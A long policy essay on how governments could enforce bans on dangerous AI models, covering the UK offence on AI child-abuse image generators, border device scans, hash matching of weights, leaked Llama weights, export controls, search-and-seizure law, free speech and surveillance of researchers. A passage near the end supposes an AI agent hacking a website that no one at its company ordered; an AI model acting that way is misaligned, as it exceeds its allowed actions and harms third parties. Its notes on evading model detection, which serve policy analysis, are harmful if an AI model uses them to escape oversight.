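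Child abuse images were already illegal, but the models used to generate them were not. Offenders make these models by training an ordinary image model further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. Some sell the resulting models for significant profits, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026).

Prosecutors will have to show that somebody made or adapted the model for this purpose. That wording should exclude a general image model that a stranger misuses, and the factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". A ban on superintelligence would be different because it would mainly target developers, including those with good intentions.

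A person charged with possession has a defence if he can prove that he received the model without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. He also has a defence if he can prove that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. The Act protects the intelligence services, Ofcom (the communications regulator) and people investigating crime. Internet companies that store users' files are not liable if they did not know what a file was and remove it promptly once they find out.

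Safety testing needed a separate rule. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) explains that developers risked committing a crime if they tested their own models and the models produced child abuse images. Ministers will now be able to authorise testers, including AI companies and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed. These testers could examine models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Parliament must approve the regulations first, and the government promised the House of Lords "strict mandatory operational safeguards", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). A wider ban would need a similar exception, because an agency could hardly identify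 banned models if its staff were not allowed to run them.

The offence does not seem to be in force yet. The commencement section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* leaves the start date to ministers, with separate decisions for Scotland and Northern Ireland. On 25 August 2026 the Act's official text still marked the offence "prospective", meaning it had no start date. There is no sign of a date or a prosecution since then.

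Some later accounts suggest that the ban is already in force. In October, Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) described it as existing law. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists offences involving "image generators" among the changes already in force. This probably refers to another offence in the same Act, on tools for making fake intimate images.

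A related European Union ban has applied since 2 December 2026 to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse images or intimate images of people who have not consented. The EU added it to the AI Act through amendments that took effect in July, the National Law Review reported. Like the Act's other bans, it covers selling, supplying and using AI systems, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act does not make it a crime to keep a file at home, so European police would need a national law like the British one to arrest someone for that.

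### A 15-second scan at the border

Another power in the British Act took effect immediately. It lets border officers scan the phone, laptop or other device of anyone entering or leaving the country if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that it holds child sexual abuse images. The traveller must permit the scan and take any steps it requires, such as unlocking the device. Refusing without reasonable cause is an offence of obstruction, for which officers can arrest the traveller and seize the device to make a full forensic copy. Forced unlocking raises questions about rights, although the scan itself covers only a narrow range of material.

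The scan takes about 15 seconds. The software looks for matches with the Child Abuse Image Database, a Home Office collection of millions of files that British police have found in earlier investigations. If it finds a match, it alerts the officer without showing the image. The scan misses anything that isn't in the database, including newly made abuse images.

The government ran a voluntary trial of the scan on travellers. More than 80 per cent of those asked consented, and officers examined 44 devices. According to the factsheet, 70 per cent of the devices yielded "actionable intelligence", and a third of this intelligence was relevant to child protection. The police and the National Crime Agency considered the results very valuable.

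They may well be right, but the trial is weak evidence of how the scan would perform on other travellers. Seventy per cent of 44 is about 31 devices. Even if officers had picked the travellers at random, with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 82 per cent.

How people were selected matters more than how many there were. The BBC reported a National Crime Agency estimate that 840,000 UK adults, or 1.6 per cent, pose a threat to children. A random group of 44 adults would include about one such person, so officers presumably approached people they already suspected. The high rate would then partly reflect how accurate those suspicions were. If everyone had one device, about 11 people also refused, and they may have had the most to hide. The published figures do not include false alarms or convictions.

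More fundamentally, the scan looks only for known images, so it would miss an illegal AI image generator on the same phone. The law also restricts the scan to images, so Parliament would have to widen the power before officers could use it to look for model weights.

Border checks are also better suited to catching child abusers than people who own banned models. According to the factsheet, many abusers travel frequently to commit offences abroad, so they have to pass border officers. But someone who wants to move a model to another country can send it over the internet without travelling.

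### Matching files against a list

An agency could compile its own list of banned models. Software usually recognises a known file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. A common method called SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a number of 256 binary digits. Identical files always produce the same number, while different files almost never do. If the list held a million models, the chance of an unrelated file matching one by accident would be about

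10⁶ ÷ 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷¹

A matching hash would be excellent evidence that a file was an exact copy of a banned model. The agency could also give its list of hashes to hosting companies without giving them the models, because nobody can rebuild a model from its hash.

But hashes work poorly for altered copies. Changing just one of the 405 billion weights in Llama 3.1 405B gives the file a completely different hash. Developers routinely compress models, convert them to other formats or train them a little further for a customer. The agency could match each new version only after finding a copy and adding its hash to the list.

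Police can identify altered photographs more easily than altered models, because software can compare how two pictures look and recognise one that somebody has resized. No test for model weights is as quick and dependable. Specialists can often tell that one model derives from another by comparing their weights or answers, but this takes time, and they need some idea of which original to compare.

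Large models would also take much longer to check, because a computer has to read a whole file to calculate its hash. At one gigabyte a second, it would read 15 gigabytes during a 15-second scan but need 13 and a half minutes for the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B. However, a file that large is hard to overlook, and officers would have good reason to ask what it was. Many image generators, by contrast, are only a few gigabytes and easily fit on a phone.

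### Working out what an unknown model is for

If a file is not on the list, investigators have to find out what the model does, and they can't simply read this from its weights. A model retrained to write malicious software can have exactly as many weights, in the same arrangement, as one retrained to summarise medical notes. The two differ by billions of small adjustments to the values of those weights. Researchers can trace some of what a model has learned, but nobody can yet list all its abilities by inspecting its weights.

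Alternatively, police can run the model and test it. For the largest models, this takes a server with eight advanced chips and people who know how to use it. A poor score would not prove that the model lacks an ability, because the ability may appear only when a user gives the model the right instructions or tools. Testing an illegal image generator can also produce illegal images, so police need the legal protection that the Act gives to investigators.

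A ban based on computation would avoid arguments about purpose, but the file alone does not show how much computation went into training. By the rule of thumb given earlier, that amount is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. An investigator can count the weights, but the training data is not in the file. A model with 20 billion weights would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after

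10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 20 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.3 × 10¹² tokens

Developers have trained models of roughly this size on far fewer tokens than that, and on more, so a legal model and a banned one could have files of the same size. Very large models are easier to judge. One with 405 billion weights would exceed the limit after only about 400 billion tokens, and a developer today would be very unlikely to train such a big model on so little data.

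Prosecutors would have to prove a model's purpose or history mostly with other evidence, such as training data, messages, chip rental bills or the advertisement used to sell it. Police already find AI tools this way in abuse cases. Officers in East Sussex linked a man to an image shared online that appeared to be AI-generated. They seized his devices and found more than 3,800 indecent images of children, along with text-to-image software, as de Wolfe reports in *Man found with AI child sex images downloaded from X escapes jail*. He was convicted only for the images.

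An American case from August 2026 also started with a tip, made to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children about a man in Illinois. Prosecutors charged him after a three-month investigation, according to CBS News' *Kane County, Illinois, man charged with turning images of children into pornography*. They allege that he used AI to alter pictures of real children and to create other pictures from scratch.

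Police looking for a banned language model would often have no report from the public to start from. An abuse image is itself illegal, and people who come across one can recognise and report it. But the text and computer code that a banned model writes may look just like a legal model's, so an operator who used it quietly might never produce anything that a stranger would think of reporting.

Even with illegal images, most of the activity may go unseen. The Internet Watch Foundation's *New AI child sexual abuse laws announced following IWF campaign* (2025) notes that offenders often generate them offline, without detection. IWF analysts assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than in the whole of 2025, Free Press Journal reports. This count covers only images the charity examined, and it cannot yet show whether the new offence deters anyone,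 because the offence had apparently not taken effect.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded the file and could pass it on. Meta itself published the weights of later versions, including Llama 3.1 405B.

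Some arithmetic shows how hard this would be to undo. Suppose police had an independent 99 per cent chance of finding and deleting each copy of a model, which is far better than any real force could expect.

| Copies in circulation | Average number left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 per cent |
| 100 | 1 | 63 per cent |
| 1,000 | 10 | over 99.9 per cent |

One surviving copy would be enough to keep a banned model available, because its owner could make more. The US government had similar trouble controlling encryption software in the 1990s and later gun-design files.

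People usually lose interest in an old model when a better one comes out. A ban on new models would prevent this, so the best models published before the ban could remain in demand for years.

A law can order people to delete files they already have. In November 2026, part of the Crime and Policing Act came into force in England and Wales, banning possession of certain pornographic images, such as depictions of strangulation. The Ministry of Justice treats possession as a continuing act, so people must delete images they saved legally before the ban, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today*. A ban on existing AI models could work the same way. Most companies would probably comply, because an employee could report them and they could lose their business.

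Private individuals would be harder to check. UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*, citing The Guardian, reports that Sarah Turner, a detective with West Mercia Police, expects compliance with the November ban to be difficult to monitor, and that Gerard Smith, who heads her unit, wants officers to focus on distributors. Police in England and Wales already arrest about 1,000 people a month for online child sexual offences, so they have plenty of experience to base this priority on. For AI models, it would mean pursuing the people who upload weights before those who only keep them.

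### Attempts to control weights and downloads

The United States briefly tried to stop weights from leaving the country. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export control on the weights of closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 2.6 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, with exceptions for firms based in closely allied countries.

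The rule did not cover published weights. This was sensible, since a licence requirement can do little about a file that anyone can download, but it left a large gap because a developer could exempt its model by publishing the weights. The rule was best suited to companies that already had commercial reasons to protect their weights, and it would have added a legal reason.

The Trump administration never enforced the control before removing it in November 2026, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. BIS agents would have had to detect a transfer between two computers, which may look like any other encrypted traffic. Employees who steal weights still risk prosecution under trade-secret law, but that law doesn't stop a company from knowingly sending its own weights abroad.

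On 29 January 2025, nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would ban imports of AI technology developed in China, as well as joint research and exports of American AI to China. Journalists at the time concluded that downloading a Chinese model could count as importing it. The reported penalties were up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for individuals, and fines of up to $100 million for companies. The bill has not become law and, like the Sanders–Casar bill, will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

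Such a law would have immediately created a huge number of potential offenders. DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that week. Investigators could have obtained records from app stores and hosting sites, but prosecutors could have charged only a tiny fraction of the people named in them. Unlike the chip smugglers, who used false labels, those people would have had little reason to think they were committing a crime.

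It can also be hard to decide whether a model is Chinese. Along with R1, DeepSeek released smaller models made by training Meta's Llama and other existing models on R1's output. A model made from Llama this way started with American weights but was finished by a Chinese company. A general ban would raise the same problem if a lawful model had been trained on a prohibited one's output. Lawmakers would have to decide how much a model could draw on a banned one before it became illegal too, and investigators would have to prove the connection.

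### Where the police could still intervene

Hosting sites are probably the most useful place to start. Anyone who wants to distribute a model widely has to put it where people can find it, which means the police can find it too. The IWF found an anonymous web page with links to image models made to imitate 128 named victims of abuse. Under the British Act, a hosting company loses its protection if it learns that a file is an illegal image generator and does not promptly remove it. A police notice could be enough to get the file taken down, at least if the company is concerned about British law.

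Large files are also expensive to distribute. A thousand downloads of an 810-gigabyte model would total 810 terabytes and cost about $40,000 at five cents a gigabyte. A host would notice that much traffic. But file-sharing networks spread the cost among their users and have no central company to receive a notice. Removing a model from the main sites would still keep it away from casual users, even if determined ones could find it elsewhere.

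Payments also give investigators evidence when somebody sells a model or charges for access to it. Bank records helped investigators reconstruct the Gatekeeper chip-smuggling scheme, and people who buy illegal image models can identify the service they paid for. This works only for offenders who want money. Meta and DeepSeek gave their models away, and someone who shared a banned model out of conviction could do the same.

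Police can more easily find someone running one of the largest models, because these models need many chips. A person who obtains Llama 3.1 405B still needs an eight-chip server to run it, which would have cost roughly $250,000 in 2025. He could rent one instead, but then a cloud company would have his payment details and perhaps his name. If he wanted to serve thousands of users, he would need many more chips and would be easier to find.

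A small group could still use a copied model without exceeding the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit. Image generators need even less computing power, and many run on the graphics card of a home gaming computer, so controls on advanced chips would not help enforce the British offence.

Informants could spare the police much of the work of testing a file. If a person keeps a model on his own computer and tells nobody, the police may never get a tip about him. A distributor is more exposed because the buyers, helpers and rivals he deals with could report him. The best-placed informants would be employees of the developer, who might hear of a planned leak while the company still held the only copies.

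## What legal limits would the agency meet at home?

Even if an employee told the agency where a banned model was, its officers would need legal authority to enter the building. In the United States, the main limit on them is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". In most of Europe, it is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, the home and correspondence.

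### Warrants

American officers who want to search private premises for evidence of a crime normally need a warrant from a judge or magistrate. To get one, they must show probable cause and specify the place and what they expect to find. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court described probable cause as a "fair probability" of finding contraband or evidence.

An employee who has seen the servers could usually provide enough evidence for a warrant, but a sensor reading alone might not. In the invented example earlier, each building the sensor flagged had only a 9 per cent chance of being illicit. Checking purchase records as well raised this to about 90 per cent, which should be enough.

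Officers need a warrant even to use some sensors. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents had pointed a thermal camera at a house to look for heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, because the public did not generally use such cameras and the image revealed something about the inside of a home. But in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Court had allowed regulators to photograph a chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant. The agency could therefore probably take thermal images of warehouses without a warrant, but it would need one to point the same camera at a house with servers in the garage.

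If officers search illegally, American courts usually keep the evidence from the jury. The main exception, from *United States v. Leon* (1984), covers officers who relied in good faith on a warrant that turned out to be defective.

European judges ask whether a search had a basis in law and was proportionate to its aim. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against France because competition inspectors had raided company offices without a judge's permission. However, the European Convention on Human Rights does not require courts to exclude illegally obtained evidence. In *Khan v. United Kingdom* (2000), the Court found that a secret police recording had violated the right to respect for private life under Article 8, but that the trial in which prosecutors used it was fair. A European agency that broke the rules might therefore lose a human-rights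 case while the conviction it had secured stood, unless national law was stricter.

### Inspections without a suspect

Regulators can often inspect a business without suspecting it of anything. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court required housing inspectors to get a warrant, but let judges grant one based on a reasonable plan for inspecting a whole area. *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) applied a similar rule to workplaces.

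If Congress required owners to declare their chips, inspectors could seek warrants to check, say, every commercial building that drew more than a megawatt, without evidence against any particular owner. This could solve much of the false-alarm problem. But the inspections would have to be for checking compliance with the declaration rules, because courts are suspicious of inspections that are really meant to gather evidence for a prosecution.

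The agency may not need a warrant for business records. Los Angeles used to require hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could be jailed for six months. The Supreme Court struck down this rule 5–4. Justice Sotomayor (2015) wrote in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* that owners must have a chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before they face a penalty. She suggested an administrative subpoena, a simple form that an officer can issue without probable cause and the owner can challenge. The police may guard the register until any challenge is decided.

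The agency could easily use such subpoenas to obtain chip registers. Surprise inspections are harder, because an owner who has time to object also has time to delete files, and an officer at the door can't stop someone from wiping a server remotely. The agency would do better to get an administrative warrant in advance without telling the owner, as the *Patel* ruling still allows.

The Court has exempted "closely regulated" industries from these requirements, but Sotomayor counted only four in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. She refused to add hotels because nothing about running one poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Supporters of a ban would argue that large AI data centres do pose such a risk. Owners would reply that the centres have no comparable history of government oversight and that most of their work is harmless. Law professor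 Rory Little thought *Patel* had narrowed the exemption (*An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*), so an agency should not count on it.

Licensing would give inspectors better access to declared sites. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant in the United States, and that meat companies may not slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. A licence for a large data centre could impose similar conditions. But the owner of a secret site would have no licence, so the agency would still have to persuade a judge to authorise a search.

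### Electricity and cloud records

American police can often get records from a company more easily than from its customer. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose much of their Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

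A federal appeals court extended this reasoning to electricity use in *United States v. McIntyre* (2011), so police could subpoena a customer's records. But another appeals court held in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) that a city utility conducted a search when its smart meters recorded household use every 15 minutes, since the data could reveal what people were doing at home. The judges found the search reasonable because the city used the data to run its grid, but warned that they might decide differently if police had easy access to it.

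The agency would rarely need electricity records more detailed than a monthly bill to find servers in a house, because sixteen chips running constantly use about as much electricity as 20 average homes. In an office block or a workshop, neither monthly bills nor more detailed records would prove much.

It is harder to tell whether obtaining cloud records counts as a search after the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union had a warrant requiring Google to identify phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that Chatrie had voluntarily shared his location with Google and that two hours of data were too little to count as a search. The Court rejected both arguments and left a lower court to decide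 whether the warrant was valid.

The majority compared location records to the emails, documents and photographs that people keep on a company's servers and still regard as their own. A private file of model weights in cloud storage would fit that description, so the agency would probably need a warrant to open it. Customers' names and payment details are easier to get, because federal law lets investigators subpoena them from a cloud company.

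The agency might also want a list of everyone who rented more than a certain number of chips. Requesting one would resemble the search in *Chatrie*, because it would start with a database and no suspect. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) argues that the decision casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information generally. But an invoice for chips reveals much less about someone's private life than a record of their movements, and the majority distinguished location data from bank records.

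Congress could reduce the uncertainty by requiring cloud companies to report large rentals of computing power. Banks already have to report large cash transactions, a duty that the Supreme Court upheld in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). European police would also need clear legal authority. In *Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to private life because police had obtained the name behind an internet address without a court order, even though they were investigating the sharing of child abuse images.

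### Devices at the border

US border officers can search luggage without a warrant or any suspicion. Appeals courts disagree about how far this power extends to phones and laptops, and the Supreme Court has apparently not settled the question. In *United States v. Touset* (2018), the court in Atlanta required no suspicion even for a full forensic examination. In *United States v. Cano* (2019), the court in San Francisco required reasonable suspicion for a forensic search, and allowed officers to look only for digital contraband, not general evidence of crime.

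Under the *Cano* rule, officers could search a laptop for a model only if the model were contraband. No general American law currently makes models contraband, but a ban on importing or possessing certain weights could. The British border power has a similar gap because it covers only child abuse images.

### Making a suspect unlock a device

Officers who lawfully seize an encrypted drive may still be unable to read it, or even to check its contents against a list of banned files. The Fifth Amendment says nobody can be forced to be a "witness against himself" in a criminal case, and American courts disagree about whether this lets a suspect refuse to reveal a password.

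The disagreement is about whether a suspect who unlocks a device is giving testimony. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court recognised that handing over documents can be testimony, because it shows that they exist and that the suspect has them. There is an exception, called a "foregone conclusion", if the government already knows those facts. Pennsylvania's highest court refused to apply the exception to a password in *Commonwealth v. Davis* (2019). New Jersey's highest court applied it to passcodes in *State v. Andrews* (2020), so prosecutors there could compel a suspect to reveal his.

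Federal appeals courts have also disagreed about police using suspects' fingerprints to unlock phones. In *United States v. Payne* (2024), one court allowed an officer to use a suspect's thumb to unlock his phone because this required no mental effort from the suspect. In *United States v. Brown* (2025), another ruled that ordering a man to unlock his phone with his thumb had forced him to reveal that he controlled the phone.

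The privilege against self-incrimination would matter much less in an investigation of an AI company, because it belongs only to individuals. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee in charge of corporate records must hand them over even if they incriminate him. The privilege would mostly protect couriers, hobbyists and people working on their own.

Britain is far more willing to punish people who refuse to cooperate, as it does with the obstruction offence for travellers who refuse the border scan. Inland, police can use an older law, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, to demand a password, usually with a judge's permission. Anyone who refuses can be imprisoned for up to two years, or five in cases involving national security or child abuse images. In *R v S* (2008), the Court of Appeal compared an encryption key to the key of a locked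 drawer, since both exist whether or not the suspect cooperates.

Such a penalty may not persuade the people the agency most wants to catch. Someone who faces 20 years for building a banned system, the maximum in the Sanders–Casar bill, has a strong reason to accept two or five years for keeping the drive locked.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Once officers have opened the drive, prosecutors have to connect its contents to a guilty person. Most serious crimes require both a forbidden act and a state of mind, such as intention or knowledge. Under a ban on AI, this would be difficult to prove against three kinds of defendant.

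Prosecutors would probably have to prove that a courier knew the drive he carried held a model of the banned kind, but not that he understood how the model worked. The reasoning comes from *Staples v. United States* (1994), which concerned a man with a rifle that someone had altered to fire automatically. He said it had never done so for him. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the feature that made the gun illegal, partly because the offence carried up to ten years in prison.

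A courier could not protect himself by refusing to look at what he carried. Courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge if a person believed that a fact was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A courier who accepted $20,000 to carry one drive and agreed never to ask what was on it would risk conviction, while a parcel company that moved the same drive for $20 would face little risk. The British law on image generators makes possession easier to prosecute, because the accused must prove his own ignorance.

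The second kind of defendant is a developer who could not predict what a training run would produce. An attempt normally requires an intention to commit the crime, so a developer who honestly expected a weaker system has not attempted to build a superintelligence. Congress could punish recklessness, which means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk. But the outcome of the trial would then depend on how large the risk was, and experts disagree enormously about that.

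An offence based on computation avoids that argument, because a developer has to plan how many chips to use and for how long. Prosecutors could show a jury the developer's budget and the cluster's logs. The law could still spare honest mistakes. If a company planned a run of 9 × 10²³ operations and a fault forced it to repeat 15 per cent of the work, the total would be 1.035 × 10²⁴. That is just over the MIRI draft's limit, but the company would not have exceeded it knowingly.

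The hardest case is a system that does something its operator never ordered. Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, has this answer for developers whose AI hacks a website: "If your product does that, you are responsible." According to MeriTalk, he was rejecting the idea that a system's autonomy excuses the company that made it.

Requiring compensation without proof of fault is fairly conventional. American law can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took every care. Criminal law requires more. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. If an AI agent broke into a server and nobody at the company behind it had wanted or expected this, prosecutors would struggle to find anyone with the necessary intent. They could not prosecute the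 software itself, because it is not a legal person.

A court could convict an operator who told an AI agent to hack a server, because he would be using the agent as a tool. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), federal courts have also held companies responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and for the company's benefit. But an AI agent is not an employee, so someone on the staff would probably still need to have a guilty state of mind. That state of mind is easier to prove after a first accident, since a manager who has read a report on one break-in can't plausibly claim that another was unimaginable.

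Congress could also create an offence that requires no guilty mind. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president because rats had contaminated food in a company warehouse. Prosecutors had to show only that his position gave him the power to prevent or correct the problem. But Park was fined only $250, and a 20-year sentence on the same basis would be much harder to defend. Australia's proposed offence of failing to prevent harm would at least let a developer argue that it had taken reasonable steps.

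Clayton's phrase also leaves open whose product it is. Once a company has published a model's weights, thousands of people may run copies, and some of them will have modified the model. Investigators would need server logs, payment records and the instructions given to the agent to find out which copy acted and who was running it. In many cases the operator would be responsible, and the original developer might never have heard of him.

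### Is a model a form of speech?

A defendant who lost on the facts could still argue that the ban violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts considered a similar argument in the 1990s, when US export rules classified encryption software as a weapon.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. The State Department told him he needed a licence. After he sued, it said the restriction covered his source code (the form of a program that people write and read) and instructions, but not the paper.

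In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, an appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one for Bernstein (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999). The majority found that the rules required scientists to get permission before publishing, gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked proper procedural safeguards. This made the rules a prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has heard it, which American courts almost never allow.

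The decision does not bind other courts. In September 1999 the court's chief judge withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug, 1999). The government relaxed its encryption rules a few months later, and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, got a more lasting ruling. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work, but the trial judge considered source code too functional to count as protected speech. The Sixth Circuit unanimously disagreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. It sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the government's new version of the export rules, without deciding whether the rules were valid.

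This reasoning probably does not cover weights. Cryptographers could read Bernstein's program and learn how it worked, but nobody can read 405 billion numbers that way, and people mostly share weights so that others can run the model. Even the *Bernstein* majority stressed that not all software is expression, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Judge Nelson's dissent in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* went further, saying that the basic function of encryption source code was to control computers, a description that fits weights better than it fits Bernstein's program.

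There is a reasonable argument that model weights are speech, since researchers publish them so that others can study them, but speech protection would not necessarily defeat a ban. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech and still upheld an order against posting it, because the law was aimed at what the program did. A ban on distributing dangerous weights would probably survive on similar grounds if Congress defined them by their function rather than by the opinions they expressed.

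Research papers have much stronger protection. The MIRI draft would forbid people to publish, teach, fund or host "Banned Research". A treaty could not override the First Amendment, since the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements do not free the government from constitutional limits. An American agency would find it easier to stop an experiment that exceeded a computing limit than to stop somebody from describing a better algorithm.

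### Nuclear secrecy

Scher and colleagues base their research rules partly on American nuclear law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is "born secret", which means it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without classified material. The government decides what to release, and a person who discloses the rest can go to prison.

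Courts have never finally decided whether the government can constitutionally ban people from publishing information about how nuclear weapons work. In 1979, a magazine called *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had compiled largely from public sources. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case after other people published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the ban.

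The case suggests that an American judge might block a paper's publication if the danger seemed grave enough. But AI research would be harder to keep secret. Nuclear weapons research began inside a government programme, while private companies and universities around the world already know how to train large models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it challenging to ban broad categories of research. They suggest starting with research funding and publication norms, since most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law. The government also has more freedom to withdraw a grant than to censor a paper.

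European courts allow prior restraints in principle but examine them closely. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a temporary ban on newspaper reports about *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. But it found that Britain had violated the right to free expression by continuing the ban after the book was published in America. An agency trying to suppress an algorithm that was already online would face the same objection.

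### Watching researchers

The MIRI draft's interviews and employment checks would cover people who had worked on restricted topics or were now working on related ones. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the two countries would place auditors in some high-risk organisations. The web version of the draft, *Article IX*, would also have officials monitor researchers' "whereabouts".

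Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are probably critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If officials interviewed each person twice a year, and each interviewer did five interviews a week for 50 weeks, the agency would need 40 interviewers for the company staff and 560 for the conference attendees. Either number is small for a national agency, so cost alone would not keep the programme narrow.

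Tracking people's movements would raise bigger legal problems in the United States. After *Chatrie*, officers who obtained a researcher's phone location from a technology company would be carrying out a search. They would normally need a warrant and probable cause, and having once worked on language models is not evidence of a crime. Travel bans would be difficult too. In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), the Supreme Court struck down a law denying passports to Communists, although in *Haig v. Agee* (1981) it let the government revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing agents. A court would probably want evidence about each person subject to a travel ban.

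The draft also recommends incentives. It cites the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they would not sell their skills abroad. AI researchers who lost their jobs under a ban might need similar help, and paying them would raise far fewer constitutional questions than putting them under surveillance.

China reportedly already restricts the movements of some AI staff. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. In September, Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the restrictions had been extended to the spouses and children of some of them. Both articles carried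 Bloomberg reporting based on unnamed people, so the second only weakly confirms the first. A Chinese ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not comment on the original report.

Some related rules are better documented. According to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), China's cabinet, the State Council, announced exit bans for people who endanger "industrial or technological security". The bans took effect on 15 September and can apply to citizens who violate technology export rules. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that the authorities could define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

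The reported restrictions are meant to keep skilled people working for China's AI industry, the opposite of a ban's purpose. But a ban would use much the same tools: a list of important researchers, a duty to report, and officials who can refuse permission.

### Would such an agency invite authoritarian abuse?

An agency with these powers would know where the country's advanced chips were and who understood how to use them. Under the MIRI draft, it might also help disable chips remotely. A government could use the same tools to shut down a newspaper's servers or threaten a researcher who criticised it. The agency's secrecy would make such abuse harder to expose, because officials could say publishing the details would help people build a superintelligence.

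Scher and colleagues raise this objection themselves and concede that governments could misuse parts of their plan. They mainly reply that the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. A ban would leave time to create institutions that could prevent this.

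They add that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts nuclear publications and conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people. If a ban expanded the government's powers, they expect that shared international control, narrowly defined authority and transparency could reduce the risk of misuse.

The comparison with an unchecked race is a serious argument, but it is persuasive only to people who think a controllable superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon. It also compares the full plan with no plan. A state could count chips and limit training runs without tracking where researchers go, and it would then have fewer powers to abuse.

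The safeguards are weak relative to the powers. Shared control would let Washington and Beijing check each other, but neither would have much reason to defend the other's citizens. A Chinese researcher whose government used the ban to punish him could not expect help from the American member of the Executive Council. The limits on authority could also change, because the draft lets the international body redefine restricted research. Under the draft, findings about researchers go to the Executive Council in reports that keep sensitive information confidential. This protects the researchers' privacy, but it would also make it hard for the public to see whether officials were abusing their powers.

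American surveillance is also an awkward precedent. In the 1970s a Senate committee under Frank Church documented how the FBI and CIA had spied on civil-rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. Congress responded with measures including a special court to approve intelligence wiretaps. The MIRI draft has no comparable domestic safeguard.

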